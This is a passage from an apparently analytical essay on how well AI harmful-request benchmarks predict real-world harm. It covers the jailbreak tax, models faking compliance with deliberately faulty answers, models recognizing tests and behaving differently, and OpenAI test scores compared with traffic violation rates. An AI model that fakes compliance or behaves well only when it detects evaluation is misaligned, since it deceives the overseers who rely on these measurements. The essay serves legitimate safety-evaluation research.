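This is still weak criterion evidence, because the labellers read the answers without testing them, and a convincing answer can be wrong. Souly and colleagues also chose prompts that anyone with internet access could give a good answer to within an hour, so that the responses would be safe to publish. A high score on such prompts is therefore poor evidence of how much danger a model adds.

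Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured correctness directly by using harmless questions with known answers, mainly school mathematics and multiple-choice biology. They made models refuse these questions, bypassed the refusals with eight jailbreaks, and calculated the share of the original accuracy that was lost:

jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy

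If a model normally solves 90% of the math problems but only 45% of those it answers under a jailbreak, it has lost half its accuracy, which is a jailbreak tax of 50%. Some jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy, while others that were about as good at preventing refusals reduced it by up to 92%. An attack success rate that counts every non-refusal would rank them as about equally dangerous. Mathematics is an imperfect stand-in for harmful tasks, however, because one wrong step ruins a calculation but may not ruin a phishing email.

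### Deliberately faulty answers

Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2026) report in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* that some models respond to harmful requests with answers that sound dangerous but contain deliberate errors that make them useless. Every output-based scorer the researchers tested wrongly rated such answers as harmful.

According to Papernotes' summary of the study, the researchers told more than 80 models to choose between refusing, complying and faking compliance. Many chose to fake it, but the choice varied unpredictably within model families. For example, Grok-3 rarely faked compliance, while Grok-4 often did. The researchers also tested eight scorers on faulty answers that models had been instructed to write. The scorers counted more of these answers as successful attacks when they came from more capable models. The results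 are good evidence that scorers mistake such answers for successful attacks, but much weaker evidence of how often models give them on an ordinary benchmark, where faking isn't offered as an option.

Suppose two models each answer 20 of 100 harmful requests and refuse the rest. All 20 of the first model's answers work, but 15 of the second's are faulty. A scorer that can't distinguish working answers from faulty ones gives both models an attack success rate of 20%, although the second gave usable help only five times. If more capable models write more convincing faulty answers, the scorer's false positive rate rises with capability, and measurement invariance fails.

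Panfilov and colleagues could detect the faulty answers with simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activations, but this requires access to the model's weights. Faulty answers can still be harmful, since a botched chemical procedure can injure someone.

### When a model recognizes a test

A harmlessness score can mislead even if every label is correct, because a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Suppose a model responds harmfully to 2% of dangerous requests when it recognizes a test and 10% when it doesn't. If it recognizes 99% of benchmark prompts as tests, its measured rate is 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 10%, or about 2.1%. If it mistakes 5% of real requests for tests, its rate in use is 0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 10%, or 9.6%. A second model that responds harmfully 4% of the time in either setting would look worse on the benchmark but be safer in use. Adding prompts or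 having people label the responses would not reveal the problem.

Models can tell many tests from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts of its own work. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of those from real conversations. It relied mostly on obvious cues such as exam-style questions. The tests covered scheming, cheating, coding and mathematics, so the figures may not apply to harmful-request benchmarks. A model that recognizes a test when asked also may not consider the possibility unprompted. GPT-5.2's reasoning traces mentioned being tested in 1.2% and 26.8% of cases in two groups of alignment tests, compared with 0.018% in real traffic.

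It is less clear whether recognizing a test changes how models respond to harmful requests. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) located the internal activity that accompanies remarks such as "the user might be testing me" in three open models, then edited the models' weights to weaken or strengthen it. The table shows how often each model carried out harmful tasks, such as forging a university transcript, that named real institutions.

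| Model | Unedited | Test awareness weakened | Test awareness strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 36% | 29% | 56% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20% | 42% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 12% | 9% | 28% |

Qwen3 complied more often when it was less likely to treat the task as a test, which is the pattern evaluators fear, but the other two models complied less often. On a sample of HarmBench prompts, the edits did not significantly change the judge's labels.

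Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, got the opposite result for QwQ-32B. They held the neurons most associated with mentions of testing at their ordinary activity level. On questions where the model's reasoning never mentioned a test, either with or without the intervention, the intervention lowered its refusal rate from 56.5% to 46.4%. Intervening on randomly chosen neurons lowered it only to 54.5%.

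They also estimated that the loss of explicit remarks about testing explained only 4% to 10% of the drop in refusals, and that about half came from the same neurons' direct effect on refusal. Unspoken recognition of a test could account for at most 39% to 47% of the drop. Suppressing test awareness may therefore suppress refusal itself, which makes such experiments hard to interpret. The opposite results for QwQ could also reflect the different tasks and measures of compliance.

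Simpler experiments change the prompt instead of the model. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 open models and found that presenting requests as hypothetical lowered outright refusals by 5.8 percentage points. On HarmBench, 21 of 140 framing effects were statistically significant, and compliance rose by as much as 30 points. An artificial-looking benchmark could therefore make some models seem less safe than they are in use. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) instead found that Qwen3-32B refused more often when it mentioned being tested, but this is only a correlation, which could arise because blatantly harmful prompts both look like tests and provoke refusals.

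### Test scores beside real traffic

The most direct criterion evidence comes from Williams and colleagues, who compared OpenAI's own test scores with violation rates in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. The conversations took place from August 2025 to March 2026 and involved four GPT-5 models. The tests, which OpenAI reports in its system cards, consist of real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. Nine categories of disallowed content and three changes of model allowed 27 checks of whether the test score and the violation rate moved in the same direction.

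The tests were right in 16 of the 27 cases, and random guessing would do at least as well about 22% of the time. They were right in seven of the 13 cases where the violation rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In each count, three of the misses were ties in the extremism category, where every model had a perfect test score.

| Category and change of model | Unsafe responses on the test | Violations per 100,000 responses in traffic |
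|---|---|---|
| Hate, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 15.9% → 2.1% | 38.0 → 17.8 |
| Sexual content, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 6.6% → 3.9% | 53.0 → 88.7 |
| Violent wrongdoing, GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 1.8% → 4.1% | 35.2 → 19.7 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 7.7% → 0.0% | 13.2 → 11.4 |
| Extremism, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.8 → 4.6 |

Apart from extremism, every category got worse on the tests between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, and every category improved between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. In traffic, some categories rose and others fell each time. The test scores may partly reflect a general change, such as in how readily a model refuses, that matters less in ordinary conversations.

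Williams and colleagues also used the relation between earlier models' test scores and violation rates to predict the rates for GPT-5.4. In five of the nine categories, their predictions were less accurate than assuming no change since GPT-5.2. For non-violent wrongdoing, they predicted 0.7 violations per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 11.4. Each prediction used data from only three earlier models, so this is a harsh test of the scores.

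The traffic data are also an imperfect standard. An AI grader labelled the violations, and nobody measured whether they led to harm. Violations are so rare that a false positive rate of 0.01% would add 10 apparent violations per 100,000 responses, more than the total for self-harm or extremism. The rates also depend on what users ask for, and they often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. The data exclude business customers, software developers using the API, and ChatGPT's temporary chats, which people who want to hide their activity might prefer.

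Replaying real conversations predicted changes better. Williams and colleagues took conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next response, and counted violations. This method correctly predicted the direction of change in 20 of 27 cases, including 12 of the 13 large changes. The same kind of grader labelled the replayed and the real responses, so any consistent grading errors would have made the two agree more closely. Outsiders can try the method on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. Across a wider set of misbehaviours, it correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time.

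This is one developer's study of its own models and tests, so it can't establish how well HarmBench or any other public benchmark predicts violations, or whether scores are comparable between companies. Safeguards outside the model make companies' scores even harder to compare. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect scores only because their developers' moderation systems blocked every attack prompt before it reached the model, so those scores describe the products. Anthropic's harmless response rates describe the model more closely because they were measured without its additional production safeguards.

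### Uses that do not require prediction

A benchmark can be useful without forecasting harm. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) gives the example of a Norwegian public agency choosing a model for public-service guidance. The agency could compare candidates on a consistent test and repeat it after each update, without claiming that the scores measure safety in actual use. Such a regression test has an advantage over traffic data because its prompts stay the same while users' requests change. However, it must be hard enough to reveal a decline. OpenAI's extremism test showed no failures for either GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4, even though the violation rate in traffic rose more than fivefold.

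Benchmarks are also better suited than replayed conversations to finding rare, severe failures, as OpenAI acknowledges in its comparison of the two methods. If a catastrophic response occurs once in 10 million conversations, replaying one million has about a 10% chance of producing it. A tester can instead write prompts aimed at that failure.

If an expert confirms that an answer would work, even one such answer proves that the model can fail in that way. A benchmark can therefore reveal at least some of the ways a model can fail, but those failures can be less common in real use than on the benchmark. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe responses to 6.7% of OpenAI's test prompts about sexual content, but the violation rate for that category in traffic was about 0.11%.
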